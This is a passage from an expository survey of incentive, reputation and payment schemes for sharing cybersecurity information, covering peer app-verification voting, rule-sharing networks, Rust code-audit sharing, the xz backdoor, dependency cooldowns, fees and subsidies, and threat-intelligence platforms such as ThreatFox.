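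Conspirators who pass the tests can still lie together about one real file. Suppose five honest neighbours and five conspirators all have a trust value of 0.9. If the honest neighbours rate a file as 1 (certainly dangerous) and the conspirators rate it as 0, the weighted average is 0.5, the same as it would be without the trust values.

Communities that combine members' ratings have to expect some members to rate strategically. Suppose a member's score is the sum of the ratings it receives. If B is in first place, one point ahead of X, and X has given B a rating of 2, X can take first place by withdrawing that rating. Loiseau shows that no symmetric rule can prevent this if it is also monotonic, which means that an additional rating never lowers a member's rank. PathRank prevents it because the scores of members ranked above X do not depend on X's ratings, which is also why PathRank resists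 fake identities.

Fear of retaliation inflates ratings. Friedman and Resnick report that eBay's founder urged users to leave negative feedback when a trade deserved it, apparently because users feared negative comments in return. Members of a security community who depend on one another's reports have at least as much reason to withhold negative ratings.

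## Members as trusted sources of software

A television that cannot reach its official app store has to get an app from somewhere else, and that copy may contain malware. In the community for household devices that Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2018, the television requests a copy from other members. This takes more trust than requesting opinions about a suspicious file, because a detector can weigh several replies, while the television runs a program that one other member sent.

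### From a question to an installed app

Suppose a television, X, wants an app that several other members already have.

1. X asks the community who has the app.
2. Members that have it reply with the fingerprint of their copy. X ignores devices too old to use keys of the recommended length.
3. X chooses the fingerprint that appears most often, on the assumption that malware has not yet spread to most of the community.
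4. If some fingerprints differ, X takes this as a sign of malware and warns the members in the minority.
5. X asks B, one of the members with the chosen fingerprint, for the app. It checks that the file has that fingerprint, and asks B's neighbours to confirm that the file came from B.

X and B may never have dealt with each other, so X relies on the neighbours to distinguish B from an impostor. B shares a secret key with each neighbour and uses each key to calculate a message authentication code, a short string that depends on both the app's file and the key. Only someone with the key can produce or check the code. B sends the codes along with the app, and X passes each code to the neighbour who shares that key with B. The neighbour recalculates the code and reports whether it matches.

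Digital signatures, which app stores use, would also authenticate software, but they may take more computing than some household devices can manage, and somebody has to certify the keys. Manufacturers could install shared keys at the factory in devices that will end up in different homes, so that no single hacked router sits between a device and all the devices that share its keys. A Java prototype has demonstrated this kind of authentication.

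The checks need only 8,960 bits of traffic, or just over a kilobyte. With fingerprints and codes of 224 bits each, ten replies take 2,240 bits, B's ten codes take another 2,240, and ten questions to B's neighbours, with their answers, take 4,480. The app itself is the main burden for B, since a 50-megabyte file is more than 40,000 times as large as all this traffic.

### How far to trust the majority

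The vote works well when infections are independent. Suppose each copy has a 20% chance of being infected, and all infected copies are identical. If X asked only one member, it would get malware 20% of the time. With nine replies, infected copies form a majority only if at least five members have them, which happens 2% of the time. The table gives the chance of an infected majority.

| Members who reply | 20% of copies infected | 40% infected | 60% infected |
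|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 10% | 35% | 65% |
| 9 | 2% | 27% | 73% |

Once more than half the copies are infected, asking more members makes things worse.

Malware can also win without a majority, because X takes the most common fingerprint. If each clean copy is equally likely to be either of two versions of the app, the clean replies are split between two fingerprints. With nine replies and 20% of copies infected, malware then wins 6% of the time, or 9% if X breaks ties at random. X can avoid the split by asking for one exact version.

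Independence is harder to ensure. Zhu and colleagues point out that attackers can cut people off from the official store to make them look elsewhere, and people cut off at the same time may well find the same substitute. If five of the nine members downloaded the app from one website with a 20% chance of serving the infected copy, that copy gets a majority 20% of the time, the same as if X had asked only one member. Similar devices, which catch the same malware, also tend to group together in the proposed community.

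An attacker can win the vote more directly by posing as ten devices to outvote nine honest ones. Each fake device needs to send only 224 bits. The check with B's neighbours does not help, because B tells X which neighbours to ask, and a fake B can name other fakes. The neighbours' codes confirm who sent the file, but the file may still be malicious. The protocol therefore needs a separate defence against Sybil attacks. Zhu and colleagues claim security only when a small enough part of the network has been compromised.

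A wrong result does further damage because X then warns members with clean copies that they have malware. A warned member may harmlessly fetch a new copy from the official store. But the protocol also lets the member circulate its copy's fingerprint so that others can check their copies, and the community would then be spreading a false threat report about the clean app.

To be more cautious, X could install software only if all the fingerprints agree. With nine replies, and a 20% chance that each replying member is independently infected, it would install malware about once in two million attempts but would give up 87% of the time. A single fake member could also block every installation.

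### Why a device would answer

Zhu and colleagues argue that a member who stays silent harms its own reputation. X records how often each member replies and how often the reply was right. If one member refuses to vouch for another, the other can later refuse to vouch for it. They do not prove that answering is an equilibrium.

The threat of retaliation is limited in practice because B does not see refusals. X sees them when it asks the neighbours about B, but the protocol has no step in which X tells B about them. X also cannot distinguish a member who ignores its first question from one who does not have the app.

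A member has little to lose from a bad reputation, because under the protocol its own trust value doesn't affect whether others send it apps. A device can therefore collect apps for years without answering anyone's requests. A good reputation may even be a burden, because members with trusted copies have to send large files. To make reputation worth having, members would have to give more help to those with higher trust values, as GUIDEX does.

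X also counts a reply as right if it matches the majority, so members gain trust by agreeing with most others. When the majority votes in favor of malware, the honest members lose trust.

These gaps may matter less for the small tasks than for the large one. Replying with a fingerprint takes so little effort that manufacturers could make it the default, and few owners would bother to turn it off. Sending the app takes more, and members have the least incentive to do it.

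The formula for combining the records also has an error. To calculate its trust in B's copy, X multiplies the probability that each member replies by the probability that the copy is trustworthy if that member does, then adds the products. This is correct only if exactly one member replies. If ten members each reply 90% of the time and are right 90% of the time, the sum is 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1, but a probability cannot exceed 1.

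Dividing by the sum of the reply probabilities, which is 9, gives a sensible 0.9, but ten confirmations then count no more than one. Multiplying the odds, as an intrusion detector can do with its neighbours' replies, makes each confirmation count. If a copy is as likely to be clean as infected, two confirmations from members who are right 90% of the time raise the odds to 81 to 1, a probability of 98.8%. This also assumes that the members do not share a source of infection.

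### Sending detection rules to the right members

Members can also share detection rules. Snort, a widely used intrusion detector, lets users write their own rules, and an expert may have one for a new flaw before any vendor does. A rule describes the attack, not the victim, so sharing one avoids much of the exposure that makes firms reluctant to send threat reports.

Snort users already exchange rules on mailing lists, which send every rule to every subscriber. *SMURFEN* (Fung, Zhu and colleagues, 2011) proposes a network that sends each rule only to members likely to need it. In the paper's example, user 1 finds a software flaw and writes a rule for it, which the network passes to users 3 and 7. User 7 finds the rule useful and accepts it. User 3, who is less experienced, first checks other members' opinions of the rule, which node 6, a randomly assigned member, keeps on record. A user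 who has accepted a rule can still reject it later if it causes too many false alarms, and this counts twice as much against its author as an immediate rejection.

To block false feedback, node 6 accepts comments only from members on a list that the author supplies. A dishonest author can list its accomplices, so the list has the same weakness as the use of neighbours in the 2018 protocol.

The network has to decide how many rules each member sends to each neighbour. A member can send at most M rules a day. Each neighbour states the most it is willing to receive, R. The weight w of a neighbour is the share of the member's rules that the neighbour finds useful, multiplied by the share of the neighbour's rules that the member finds useful. The member chooses the number s that it sends to each neighbour so as to maximise the sum of

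w · ln(1 + s/R)

over all its neighbours. When no other limit applies, the solution is

s = (w/W) · (M + the sum of all R) − R

where W is the sum of the weights. A neighbour who asks for more therefore gets less, as in GUIDEX. Here, though, the designers let every neighbour act on this. Each one lowers its request until it equals the number of rules it receives. The requests then add up to M, and the solution becomes

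s = (w/W) · M

For example, a member might be able to send 10 rules a day. It and neighbour A each find 80% of the other's rules useful, so A's weight is 0.64. It and neighbour B each find 40% of the other's rules useful, so B's weight is 0.16. The member therefore sends 8 rules a day to A and 2 to B.

Zhu, Fung and colleagues, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Rule Sharing Mechanism in Networked Intrusion Detection Systems*, prove that an equilibrium exists in which every member receives exactly what it requests. They show that the equilibrium is unique if each neighbour's share w/W, multiplied by the number of neighbours, is below 2. Uniqueness doesn't require this condition, though. A member with three neighbours, one of whom has an 80% share, fails it, but adding up the equations for the requests still gives a total of M and a single solution.

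At this equilibrium, nobody can get more rules by changing a request. But, as in GUIDEX, the designers assume that members want to help their neighbours, so members are selfish only in what they request.

The number of rules a neighbour sends does not appear in the formula either, and matters only through how members estimate usefulness. Each member uses a cautious estimate that has a 90% chance of being below the true figure and rises as evidence accumulates. With the paper's forgetting factor of 0.95 a day, a neighbour whose rules are useful 80% of the time scores about 0.68 if it sends one rule a day and 0.76 if it sends ten. Sending ten times as many rules therefore brings it about 12% more rules in return. This is a weak reward for prolific authors, though a member who sends nothing has no record to raise its score.

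### What the rule-sharing simulations found

Fung and colleagues compared their network with a mailing list. A fifth of the members were experts, 90% of whose rules were useful, and the rest were novices, 10% of whose rules were useful. Each member wrote one rule a day, and the network sent each member at most 20 a day. On a mailing list of 130 members, each would receive 129 rules a day, of which 26%, or about 33, would be useful. The network kept to its limit and delivered a higher share of useful rules, especially to experts. But the mailing list would deliver more useful rules in total, since the network was limited to 20 rules per member. The network's advantage is that it saves members' time, because someone on the mailing list would have to inspect 129 rules to find the 33 useful ones.

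In a network of 30 members, the number of useful rules a member received rose steadily with its expertise and with the number of rules it wrote. Sending rules to random neighbours gave no such reward. Always sending them to a few favourites rewarded expertise, but members of equal skill got very different results depending on their group.

The network also coped with two kinds of misbehaviour. When a member sent more and more rules to swamp the others, the limits its neighbours had set capped its effect. When a member with a good record started sending junk on day 40, its score dropped quickly.

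Everyone else in these simulations followed the protocol, and a member's expertise was the same for every recipient. But real rules fit some networks better than others, which is the main reason for choosing recipients.

### Reviewing code once for many users

A user can read a detection rule before installing it, but few people can do the same with a large program. Comparing fingerprints does not help if the developer's own release is malicious, because all the copies match, so somebody has to read the code.

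Most users of open-source packages leave code review to others. In *Trusting code in the wild* (2024), a survey of developers who use the programming language Rust, respondents seldom reviewed changes in the packages they used, and 29 gave the difficulty of reviewing everything as a reason. Many relied on the contributors' reputation. The packages' own developers often do not review every update either. In *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, Imtiaz and Williams (2022) examined the ten latest updates of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four registries and found that only 9% of the packages had all ten fully reviewed.

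Mozilla's *Cargo Vet* is the manual for a tool that lets Rust projects share code reviews. According to the manual, people usually skip reviewing the packages they use because it is too much work. The tool checks every package against audits by the project's own staff or by organisations the project trusts, and rejects new code that none of them has audited. If a trusted organisation has audited an earlier version, the developer has to read only the changes. In one of the manual's examples, this cuts the reading from 2,033 lines to 17.

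Sharing audits saves more work when projects use more of the same packages. When Mozilla wrote the manual, its Firefox browser used 406 outside packages, the Rust compiler 357 and another project, Wasmtime, 310. All three used the same 107 packages, which would take 321 audits if each project worked alone. Sharing would eliminate 214 of those, about a fifth of all the audits the three projects needed.

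Sharing software audits overcomes one of the usual obstacles to sharing. A published audit is a public good, but the project needed the audit anyway, and publishing it reveals little beyond which packages the project uses. Google's *Open sourcing our Rust crate audits* (2023) explains that its teams had been auditing the same packages separately, so the company began sharing the results internally and then with everyone.

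A project can still free ride by waiting for another project to audit a package first. A developer who needs the package immediately can add it to a list of exemptions and use it unaudited. Mozilla recommends shrinking this list over time, but nothing forces a project to do so. Projects also have to take the auditor's word for the quality of an audit. The tool limits the damage from a bad audit because if project A trusts B's audits and B trusts C's, A does not automatically accept C's.

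Some tools try to score a package's safety so that users don't have to read its code. *Cargo Sherlock* (Hassnain, Basu and colleagues, 2025) assigns a weight to each assumption a user would have to make to believe that a package is safe, and looks for the set with the lowest total weight. By default, relying on a passed audit or a trusted author has a weight of 5, and believing without evidence has a weight of 100. The paper tests the tool on fake versions of the 100 most downloaded Rust packages, with altered names and authors. The tool rated most of the fakes as critical risks but 25 as safe, probably because neither their code nor the packages they relied on did anything suspicious. This is less of a failure than it seems, because the fakes contained the original, harmless code.

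### The xz backdoor

All these methods give weight to a good record. An attacker built up such a record to plant a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression library that many Linux systems use and that Lasse Collin had maintained since 2009, mostly alone. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) reconstructs the attack from the project's code, emails and GitHub activity.

Someone using the name Jia Tan first sent a patch in October 2021. In May and June 2022, accounts that were probably fake pressed Collin by email to take on more maintainers. Tan made the project's releases from December 2022, set up its GitHub page and became the contact for bug reports. Much of Tan's work was on documentation and translations, which attracted little scrutiny. The first malicious change came in January 2024, and a release containing the backdoor followed on 24 February. The backdoor would have let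 the holder of a secret key take control of affected computers through SSH, the usual program for remote logins.

A Microsoft developer found the backdoor on 28 March after noticing that SSH logins were using too much processing power. The backdoor had reached test versions of Fedora, a Linux distribution, but there were no known victims.

Only eight of Tan's changes were malicious. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) puts Tan's total at more than 500 patches across several projects. Under the simple formula for trust values, a record of 500 good patches scores 501/502, or 0.998. Even if everyone had recognised the eight malicious patches immediately, the score would still have been 0.98. Probation deters people who gain little from a single betrayal, but it did not deter Tan, who was willing to do more than two years of useful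 work for one.

Every copy of the infected release had the same fingerprint, so a vote among users would have approved it unanimously. Comparing the package that Tan prepared for distributors with the project's public repository could have caught part of the attack, because the code that activated the backdoor was only in the package. Przymus and Durieux explain that nobody found the difference odd, because release packages normally differ from the repository.

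Reproducible builds, which the attack made more popular, address a related problem. A build is reproducible if everyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same file. Independent volunteers can then compile a program themselves and compare fingerprints with the official version. This is a better vote than the one in the 2018 protocol, because a website that serves infected copies cannot influence volunteers who start from the source. But volunteers who started from Tan's release package would have reproduced the backdoor. To detect it, they would have had to start from the repository or check the package against it.

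Auditors who use Mozilla's tool inspect the package as published, which is the right place to look. They might still have missed the payload, because Tan had disguised it as a test file, which is common in a compression library. The tool also lets projects skip the audit for developers they trust, and a maintainer like Tan would have been an obvious candidate.

### Who pays for the reviewing

Much of the shared reviewing in Rust comes from company staff. Chromium's instructions, for example, require anyone who adds a package to ChromeOS to audit it, though they can ask for help if that means reading 10,000 lines or more. Smaller projects can import the results for free, at no extra cost to the companies. But companies audit what they use, so a package that none of them needs may never be audited.

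A volunteer alternative, *cargo-crev*, has had less success. Developers publish signed reviews and decide whose to believe through a web of trust, in which people vouch for one another. The project's founder started it in 2018, hoping that developers could together cover most of the packages they used if each reviewed a few. Lib.rs, a directory of Rust packages, listed only 407 downloads a month for *cargo-crev* in April 2025, although downloads do not measure how many reviews people write. Reviewers have less incentive than in Mozilla's system, where they need the results for their work.

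Language models could reduce the work of reviewing code. dpc.pw's *llm reviews in cargo crev* announces that cargo crev now supports reviews written with their help. Przymus and Durieux warn that the same models make it easier for attackers to build a record like Tan's out of translations and small fixes. They suggest crediting automated contributions to the tool that produced them, so that nobody earns trust for work a program did.

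Other users adopt a "dependency cooldown", waiting some days before installing a new version in the hope that somebody else will find any malware first. Brockmeier (2026), in *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*, reports that the developer William Woodruff looked at ten prominent attacks and found that detection usually took less than a week. Woodruff estimated that waiting seven days would cut exposure by 80 to 90%. The xz backdoor, one of the exceptions, went unnoticed for 33 days, until someone running the new version found it.

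Cal Paterson's *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* (2026) objects that people who do not wait become unpaid testers: "I don't want my security to depend on someone else getting hacked first." Woodruff replied that those who wait rely mainly on security companies, which earn money by finding malware quickly. If that is right, the companies' customers pay for everyone's protection, and widespread waiting would do little harm as long as the companies keep scanning. It would still delay discoveries like the xz one, which came from ordinary use, and it would delay security fixes unless users make exceptions for them.

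Paterson would rather have the package registries hold back every new release for a few days while scanners and volunteers examine it, so that nobody tests it unwittingly. Debian, a Linux distribution run by volunteers, already makes packages wait 2 to 10 days before they enter its testing version. The registries could fund the work by charging companies for a faster review. The foundation that runs Python's registry also recently received $1.5 million from the AI company Anthropic, partly for this kind of security.

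## Fees, payments and shutting out non-contributors

A package registry could charge companies for faster reviews and spend the money on everyone's safety. A security community can similarly charge for its threat reports and refund members who contribute. In the ten-member example, the community could charge every member 3.5 a month and refund the fee to anyone who sends a report. If all the others report, a member nets 6 by reporting and 5.5 by staying silent. Any refund above 3, the cost of sending a report, makes reporting the better choice.

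As with any such fee, members stay only if the community keeps its reports private. If the reports are public, changing the fee can't help. Each member would need 9 a month to match what they could get by leaving. That is 90 in total, but full sharing produces only 60, so the other 30 would have to come from someone outside the community.

A community of five could keep all its members even with public reports. Each member would get 4 − 3 = 1. If one left, each report would be worth 3 to the remaining members, the same as it costs to send, so they would gain nothing by continuing. If they stopped, the one who left would get 0. In a community of ten, the remaining members would keep sharing after one left, so leaving is attractive.

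### Why no scheme always works

When an organisation spends on security, it also protects others, because they face fewer infected neighbours. Nobody can shut them out of this protection. In *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, Naghizadeh and Liu (2015) proved that no system of fees and rewards can guarantee, in every such case, that everyone spends the socially optimal amount, everyone takes part voluntarily and the fees cover the rewards.

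The proof needs only one kind of network in which the three conditions conflict. One such network has a hub, such as a hosting company, connected to several clients. The hub's security protects everyone, while a client's protects only that client and the hub. Suppose there are nine clients, a unit of security costs 10, and an organisation protected by y units expects to lose 100 · e^(−y). Clients spend nothing in all the situations below, because the hub's spending protects them.

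| Situation | Hub spends | Hub's spending plus expected loss | Each client's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub stays out of the scheme | 23.0 | 33.0 | 10 |
| Everyone takes part | 46.1 | 47.1 | 1 |
| One client leaves | 45.0 | 46.1 | 1.1 |

The hub will take part only if it receives at least 14 from the scheme. The clients together gain 81 when it does, so they could easily afford this. But each client expects the others to keep the scheme going if it leaves. It would lose 1 by staying and 1.1 by leaving, so it will pay at most 0.11 to stay. The nine clients together therefore pay at most 1, which leaves the scheme 13 short. With N organisations in total, the shortfall is 10 · (ln N − 1), so the scheme fails whenever there are three or more.

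Two well-known mechanisms fail here, one because it runs a deficit and the other because clients would rather leave. The Pivotal mechanism pays each participant what its presence saves the others, or charges it what its presence costs them. The hub receives 81 and each client pays 0.05. Everyone takes part, but the organiser loses about 80. Under the Externality mechanism, participants propose spending levels and prices for everybody, and each ends up paying in proportion to its benefit from the spending. Payments always add up to zero. The hub receives 41.4, each client pays 4.6, and each of the ten ends up with a total cost of 5.6, which is less than with no scheme. However, a client that left would bear a cost of only 1.1.

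Naghizadeh and Liu also found cases in which all three conditions hold. In some of these, members depend more on each other's spending than on their own, and if a member leaves, the rest stop spending and it has to protect itself. They also give a proof that uses an approximation to the weakest-link case. The closer the approximation, the larger the group has to be before the scheme fails. At one level of accuracy it fails above 9 members, and at twice that level it fails above 43.

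### Shutting people out

A security community can withhold reports from non-contributors more easily than it can withhold the general safety that comes from them. Wash and MacKie-Mason (2008), in *A Social Mechanism for Home Computer Security*, apply this to home users, who often don't know whether to let a program through their firewall. They propose a service that collects users' decisions, along with information about the users and how they use their computers, and gives each user personal advice on what to allow. Users need a reason to contribute because they have to hand over private information. Wash and MacKie-Mason use an economic model to show that treating the service as an excludable public good, one that can be withheld from non-contributors, can work better than a system without such social motivators.

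In the ten-member example, the community could send its reports only to members who report, without using money. A member who stays silent then loses 6 instead of 0.5, a much stronger incentive than the refundable fee. But this also shuts out members who have nothing to report, such as a small utility with no security staff. The community would lose nothing by sending the utility nine reports, so excluding it wastes a benefit of 9. With the refundable fee, the utility pays 3.5 and nets 5.5, and the community has 3.5 left to spend.

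Under either rule, a member who joins and reports gets k − 3, where k is the number of others who report. Joining therefore beats staying out only if more than three others report. Until a new community has that many reporters, exclusion is not much of a threat.

### Paying first and charging later

Tosh, Sengupta and colleagues, in *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Framework for Cyber-threat Information Sharing*, study how an exchange can do this by changing its fee over time. They call it CYBEX, after a framework for exchanging security information that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, took up. In their model, firms meet in pairs. Two firms that both take part each gain an extra benefit b. A firm that takes part also bears a cost x of sharing and pays a fee c. If a fraction α of all firms take part, a firm that joins gains on average

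α·b − x − c

compared with one that stays out. Firms gradually copy whatever pays better, so α changes at the rate

α(1 − α)(α·b − x − c)

The share that joins rises if α is above (x + c)/b and falls if it is below. The only stable outcomes are that everyone joins or nobody does.

The table shows the fraction of firms that must already take part for the exchange to grow when b is 10 and x is 3.

| Fee | Fraction needed |
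|---|---|
| Exchange pays each firm 4 | None |
| 0 | 30% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 6 | 90% |
| 8 | Impossible |

Tosh and colleagues advise the exchange to pay firms to join at first and start charging once enough have joined. In one example, an exchange that has attracted 60% of firms can charge 2 and still grow. Once every firm has joined, it could charge almost 7, but that would be unwise. At a fee of 6, if slightly more than a tenth of the members left, the rest would leave too.

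In this model, every firm that joins also shares, so nobody can join and stay silent. Tosh, Molloy and colleagues, in *Cyber-Investment and Cyber-Information Exchange Decision Modeling*, let firms choose how much to share. A firm that shares an amount l, while the others together share F, receives a reward proportional to

l · (Γ + l − F) / F

where Γ is the most that all firms could share. The reward is large when the others share little, and shrinks as they share more, so that the exchange can eventually run without it. A firm that shares nothing gets no reward.

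A silent firm still receives everything the others share. Suppose ten firms can each share up to 10 units. If the other nine share only 20 in total, a firm that shares its full 10 earns a reward of 45 on top of the 20 it receives. If the others share all 90, the reward is only 2.2. The firm then gets 92.2 by sharing and 90 by staying silent, before subtracting the harm that sharing does to its reputation. Withholding the reward therefore discourages free riding least when everyone else is sharing. To keep sharing at that level, the exchange would probably have to withhold the reports from silent firms as well.

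### Subsidies from outside

A government or other central body can pay for reports without having to balance its budget. If it paid 3.5 for each report in the ten-member example, a member who reported would net 9 − 3 + 3.5 = 9.5, more than the 9 an outsider gets, even if all the reports are public. The body would spend 35 a month, and the members' combined payoff would rise from 0 to 95.

Collins, Xu and Brown (2021), in *Paying Firms to Share Cyber Threat Intelligence*, calculate the smallest payments that would make sharing profitable for competing firms. They warn that offering every firm less can leave only one Nash equilibrium, in which no firm shares. The same happens in the ten-member example, where an offer of 3.1 brings in ten reports and an offer of 2.9 brings in none. Halving a sufficient subsidy may therefore end all sharing.

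Paying firms different amounts is most valuable when their positions in the network linking them differ greatly. It also becomes more valuable when their reporting costs differ. Suppose five of ten members could report at a cost of 1 and the other five at 3. A uniform payment would have to be at least 3 each, or 30 in total, to get all ten to report, while individual payments could total 20. But the body making the payments would have to know each member's costs, and members would have a reason to exaggerate them.

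### Insurance instead of a membership fee

The banking industry's sharing centre, FS-ISAC, relies on fees from its members. In January 2009 one member, the payment processor Heartland, disclosed a breach that closely resembled one at the retailer TJX two years earlier. Liu, Zafar and Au (*Rethinking FS-ISAC*, 2013) blame cases like this partly on how such centres charge their members. They model two firms under three kinds of fee.

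| Fee | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Free membership | One firm shares and the other free rides, or neither shares |
| Larger firms pay more and receive more information | The same, but the firm that shares may be the one with less to gain |
| Firms pay for the amount of information they request | Neither shares, if the price rises in proportion to the total collected |

None of these fees depends on how much a firm contributes. The refundable fee does, but Liu and colleagues point out that a centre can hardly tell how much information a member is withholding.

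Liu and colleagues propose replacing the fee with an insurance premium equal to the average expected loss of all members. The pooled premiums compensate members who suffer a breach. Shared information lowers everyone's losses and therefore the premium, so each member has some reason to share. They conclude that the plan raises sharing to the social optimum and eliminates free riding.

That conclusion is wrong, because a member's premium reflects only a small part of what its sharing saves. In the ten-member example, a report that reduces the others' losses by 9 lowers the average loss, and therefore the sender's premium, by 0.9. Sending the report costs 3, so the member still does not send it. The proof compares two formulas that look the same, but the symbol for security spending stands for a different amount in each, because insured firms spend less than the ideal amount.

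Members spend less on security because the plan also covers their own breaches. In a plan with 100 members, a firm that prevents $10 of its own expected losses saves 10 cents on its premium. Liu and colleagues had rejected Varian's earlier idea of fining whoever is responsible for a failure, partly because firms might rely on the payouts and neglect their security, but their own plan has the same weakness.

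They also simulated 100 firms for 120 months. With the plan, total losses tended to fall over time, although they were sometimes higher in the first few months because firms paid the premium out of their security budgets. Because the simulation assumed that insured firms share and uninsured firms don't, it shows that sharing can reduce losses but doesn't test whether insurance makes firms share.

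An equal premium would also drive away small firms. If a large firm expects to lose 10 and a small one 2, each would pay 6. Liu and colleagues have the large firm pay the small one half the difference, or 4, so that the large firm pays 10 in total and the small one 2. Each then pays what it expected to lose without the plan, and both benefit if sharing reduces losses.

### Dividing the gains

Fees can also depend on how much each member adds to the community. Vakilinia and Sengupta (2019), in *Fair and private rewarding in a coalitional game of cybersecurity information sharing*, set rewards and fees with the Shapley value, a rule for dividing what a group earns together. The rule credits each member with the average increase in the group's total when that member joins, taken over all possible joining orders.

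For example, suppose A is a security firm with good reports, B is a bank and C is a small shop. Each gains nothing alone. A and B together gain 12 from sharing, A and C gain 6, B and C gain nothing, and all three gain 18.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 12 | 0 |
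| C, B, A | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 9 | 6 | 3 |

Most of the benefit may go directly to B and C. If better protection is worth 2 to A, 11 to B and 5 to C, then B pays 5, C pays 2 and A receives 7. The payments always balance because the shares add up to the total gain. Vakilinia and Sengupta also consider the nucleolus, which divides the gains so that the largest complaint of any group is as small as possible. A group's complaint is the amount it could earn by itself minus the amount it receives. In this example, both rules give the same division.

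No pair could do better by leaving with its own reports. For example, A and B together receive 15 and would earn 12 without C. But this assumes that members who leave lose access to the others' reports. If A's reports were public, C could leave and keep its full benefit of 5, rather than the 3 it has after paying.

Calculating the Shapley value requires an estimate of what every possible group would earn. Ten members can form 1,023 groups, and 30 can form more than a billion. A fee may also reveal something about the member who pays it. If C's fee suddenly tripled, the others could guess that C had been poorly protected against a recent threat. Vakilinia and Sengupta therefore add differential privacy, which uses random noise to hide how any one organisation's data affected the published result, but this makes the fees slightly less fair.

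### A market for alerts

A community could also let members set their own prices. *TRIDEnT* (Alexopoulos, Vasilomanolakis and colleagues, 2019) describes a market in which organisations sell each other live streams of alerts from their intrusion detectors. A seller advertises the type of detector and network, the expected number of alerts and the price, for example ten alerts an hour at $1 each. Buyers make offers and the seller chooses which to accept, so a company need not sell to a rival it distrusts. The researchers built a working prototype on Ethereum, a public ledger that can run programs, so no single company has to operate the market.

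The model used to justify the market has two defenders who may be attacked in every round. Attacks are more likely if either defender was attacked in the previous round, and each can pay the other to reveal whether it was. For example, suppose each defender's chance of being attacked is 50% if either was attacked in the previous round and 10% otherwise. Preparing a defence costs 30, and an attack on an unprepared defender costs 100. A defender that was attacked two rounds ago but not in the last round thinks there is a 50% chance that the other was attacked in the last round. Its own risk is therefore 30%, and it expects to lose 30 whether it prepares or not.

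A buyer of the information can prepare only when necessary, which lowers its expected cost by 10, to 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 20. It pays only if there was an attack to report, which is half the time, so it would pay up to 20 per report. A sale benefits both sides if disclosing the attack costs the seller less than 20. Alexopoulos and colleagues prove that attack patterns leading to a sale recur forever. Their model assumes the seller always tells the truth, so the proof does not cover sales of invented alerts.

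The market relies mainly on ratings to guard against bad sellers. A buyer pays a deposit and gets part of it back for rating the stream at the start and the rest for rating it again at the end, so a seller cannot earn a good rating and then let the quality drop. The buyer gets the deposit back whether or not the ratings are honest.

New members have to destroy some of their cryptocurrency to join, which makes fake identities expensive. Their starting trust value is

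1 − 1/(1 + log₂(r + 1))

where r is the amount destroyed as a multiple of a basic fee. Paying the basic fee gives a trust value of 0.5, paying 20 times as much gives 0.81, and reaching 0.9 takes 511 times as much. Honest newcomers can therefore join cheaply, but an attacker has to pay a great deal to look trustworthy from the start.

It is hard to stop a buyer from copying a stream of alerts and reselling it, which ends the seller's control over who gets them. Marking each copy would not help much, because the reseller could find and remove the marks. Fake alerts could serve as hidden marks, but they would make the stream less useful. Alexopoulos and colleagues suggest that sellers check buyers' reputations and that buyers be suspicious of anyone who offers a very large number of streams. They acknowledge that reselling remains an open problem.

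### Counting contributions

A scheme that pays members according to their contributions has to measure those contributions, and the easiest way is to count them. But members can inflate the count, because security software automatically produces large numbers of raw events, and sending them unfiltered takes far less work than investigating one attack and writing a report.

Suppose the ten members put their fees of 3.5 into a pot and divide the 35 according to the number of reports each sends. A genuine report costs 3, and a page of raw events that counts as a report costs 0.1. Both earn the same, so nobody sends genuine reports. If the others send m reports in total, a member who sends n receives 35n/(n + m), and each wants to send more as long as another report would earn more than the 0.1 it costs. In equilibrium, each member sends about 32 a month. Everyone gets their 3.5 back but has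 spent just over 3 on worthless reports, and the community has to sort through more than 300 of them.

Al-Ibrahim, Mohaisen and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Free Riding*, propose scoring the quality of contributions with four measures.

- Correctness: whether the contributor's label for a threat matches the verified one.
- Relevance: whether the threat matters to the other members.
- Utility: how informative the contribution is. The full name of a malware family scores higher than "trojan", which scores higher than "suspicious".
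- Uniqueness: whether anyone else has already sent it.

The overall score is a weighted sum of the four. Because nobody has verified every file in advance, a program learns from files that analysts have checked and predicts the correct label for new ones.

Al-Ibrahim and colleagues tested all the measures except uniqueness on the labels that antivirus vendors gave to about 12,000 malware samples on VirusTotal between 2011 and 2013. Some vendors that labelled very many samples had quality scores close to zero. Several others ranked much higher by quality than by volume. The researchers suggest that the high-volume, low-quality vendors may be free riders.

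The ranking may be unfair to some vendors, because an antivirus product can protect its users by blocking a file as "suspicious" without identifying the malware family. The ranking also depends on the weights. The researchers gave malware aimed at particular organisations five times the weight of malware that floods websites with traffic, but a company that hosts websites might reverse those weights. A community therefore has to agree on what its members need before it can score their contributions, and someone has to hold the verified answers. Paying for truthful reports requires other methods when nobody can verify them.

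### ThreatFox's credits

Some platforms reward contributors without spending money. ThreatFox, a free site launched by the Swiss project abuse.ch in March 2021, lets volunteers share malicious addresses and file fingerprints, known as indicators. According to abuse.ch's *Introducing ThreatFox*, contributors earn five credits for each indicator, and users can offer credits for indicators they request. When researchers studied the site in 2022, the credits bought nothing but determined a contributor's place on a public list.

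Anyone can download ThreatFox's data without registering, so the site cannot exclude people who don't contribute. By July 2022 it had published 767,396 indicators from anonymous users and 106 named contributors. Jollès, Gillard and colleagues (2023), in *Building Collaborative Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure Protection*, found that 10% of the users supplied about 98% of these indicators. A few volunteers also made most of the submissions in the COVID-19 coalition.

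After the first 111 days, the number of indicators grew roughly as the platform's age to the power of 2.15, so it more than quadrupled when the age doubled. After an initial burst, however, new contributors joined at a steady rate of about one every five days. Jollès and colleagues attribute the burst to people who had already worked together on abuse.ch's older platforms. The existing trust between these people may explain much of the site's success, whether or not the credits helped.

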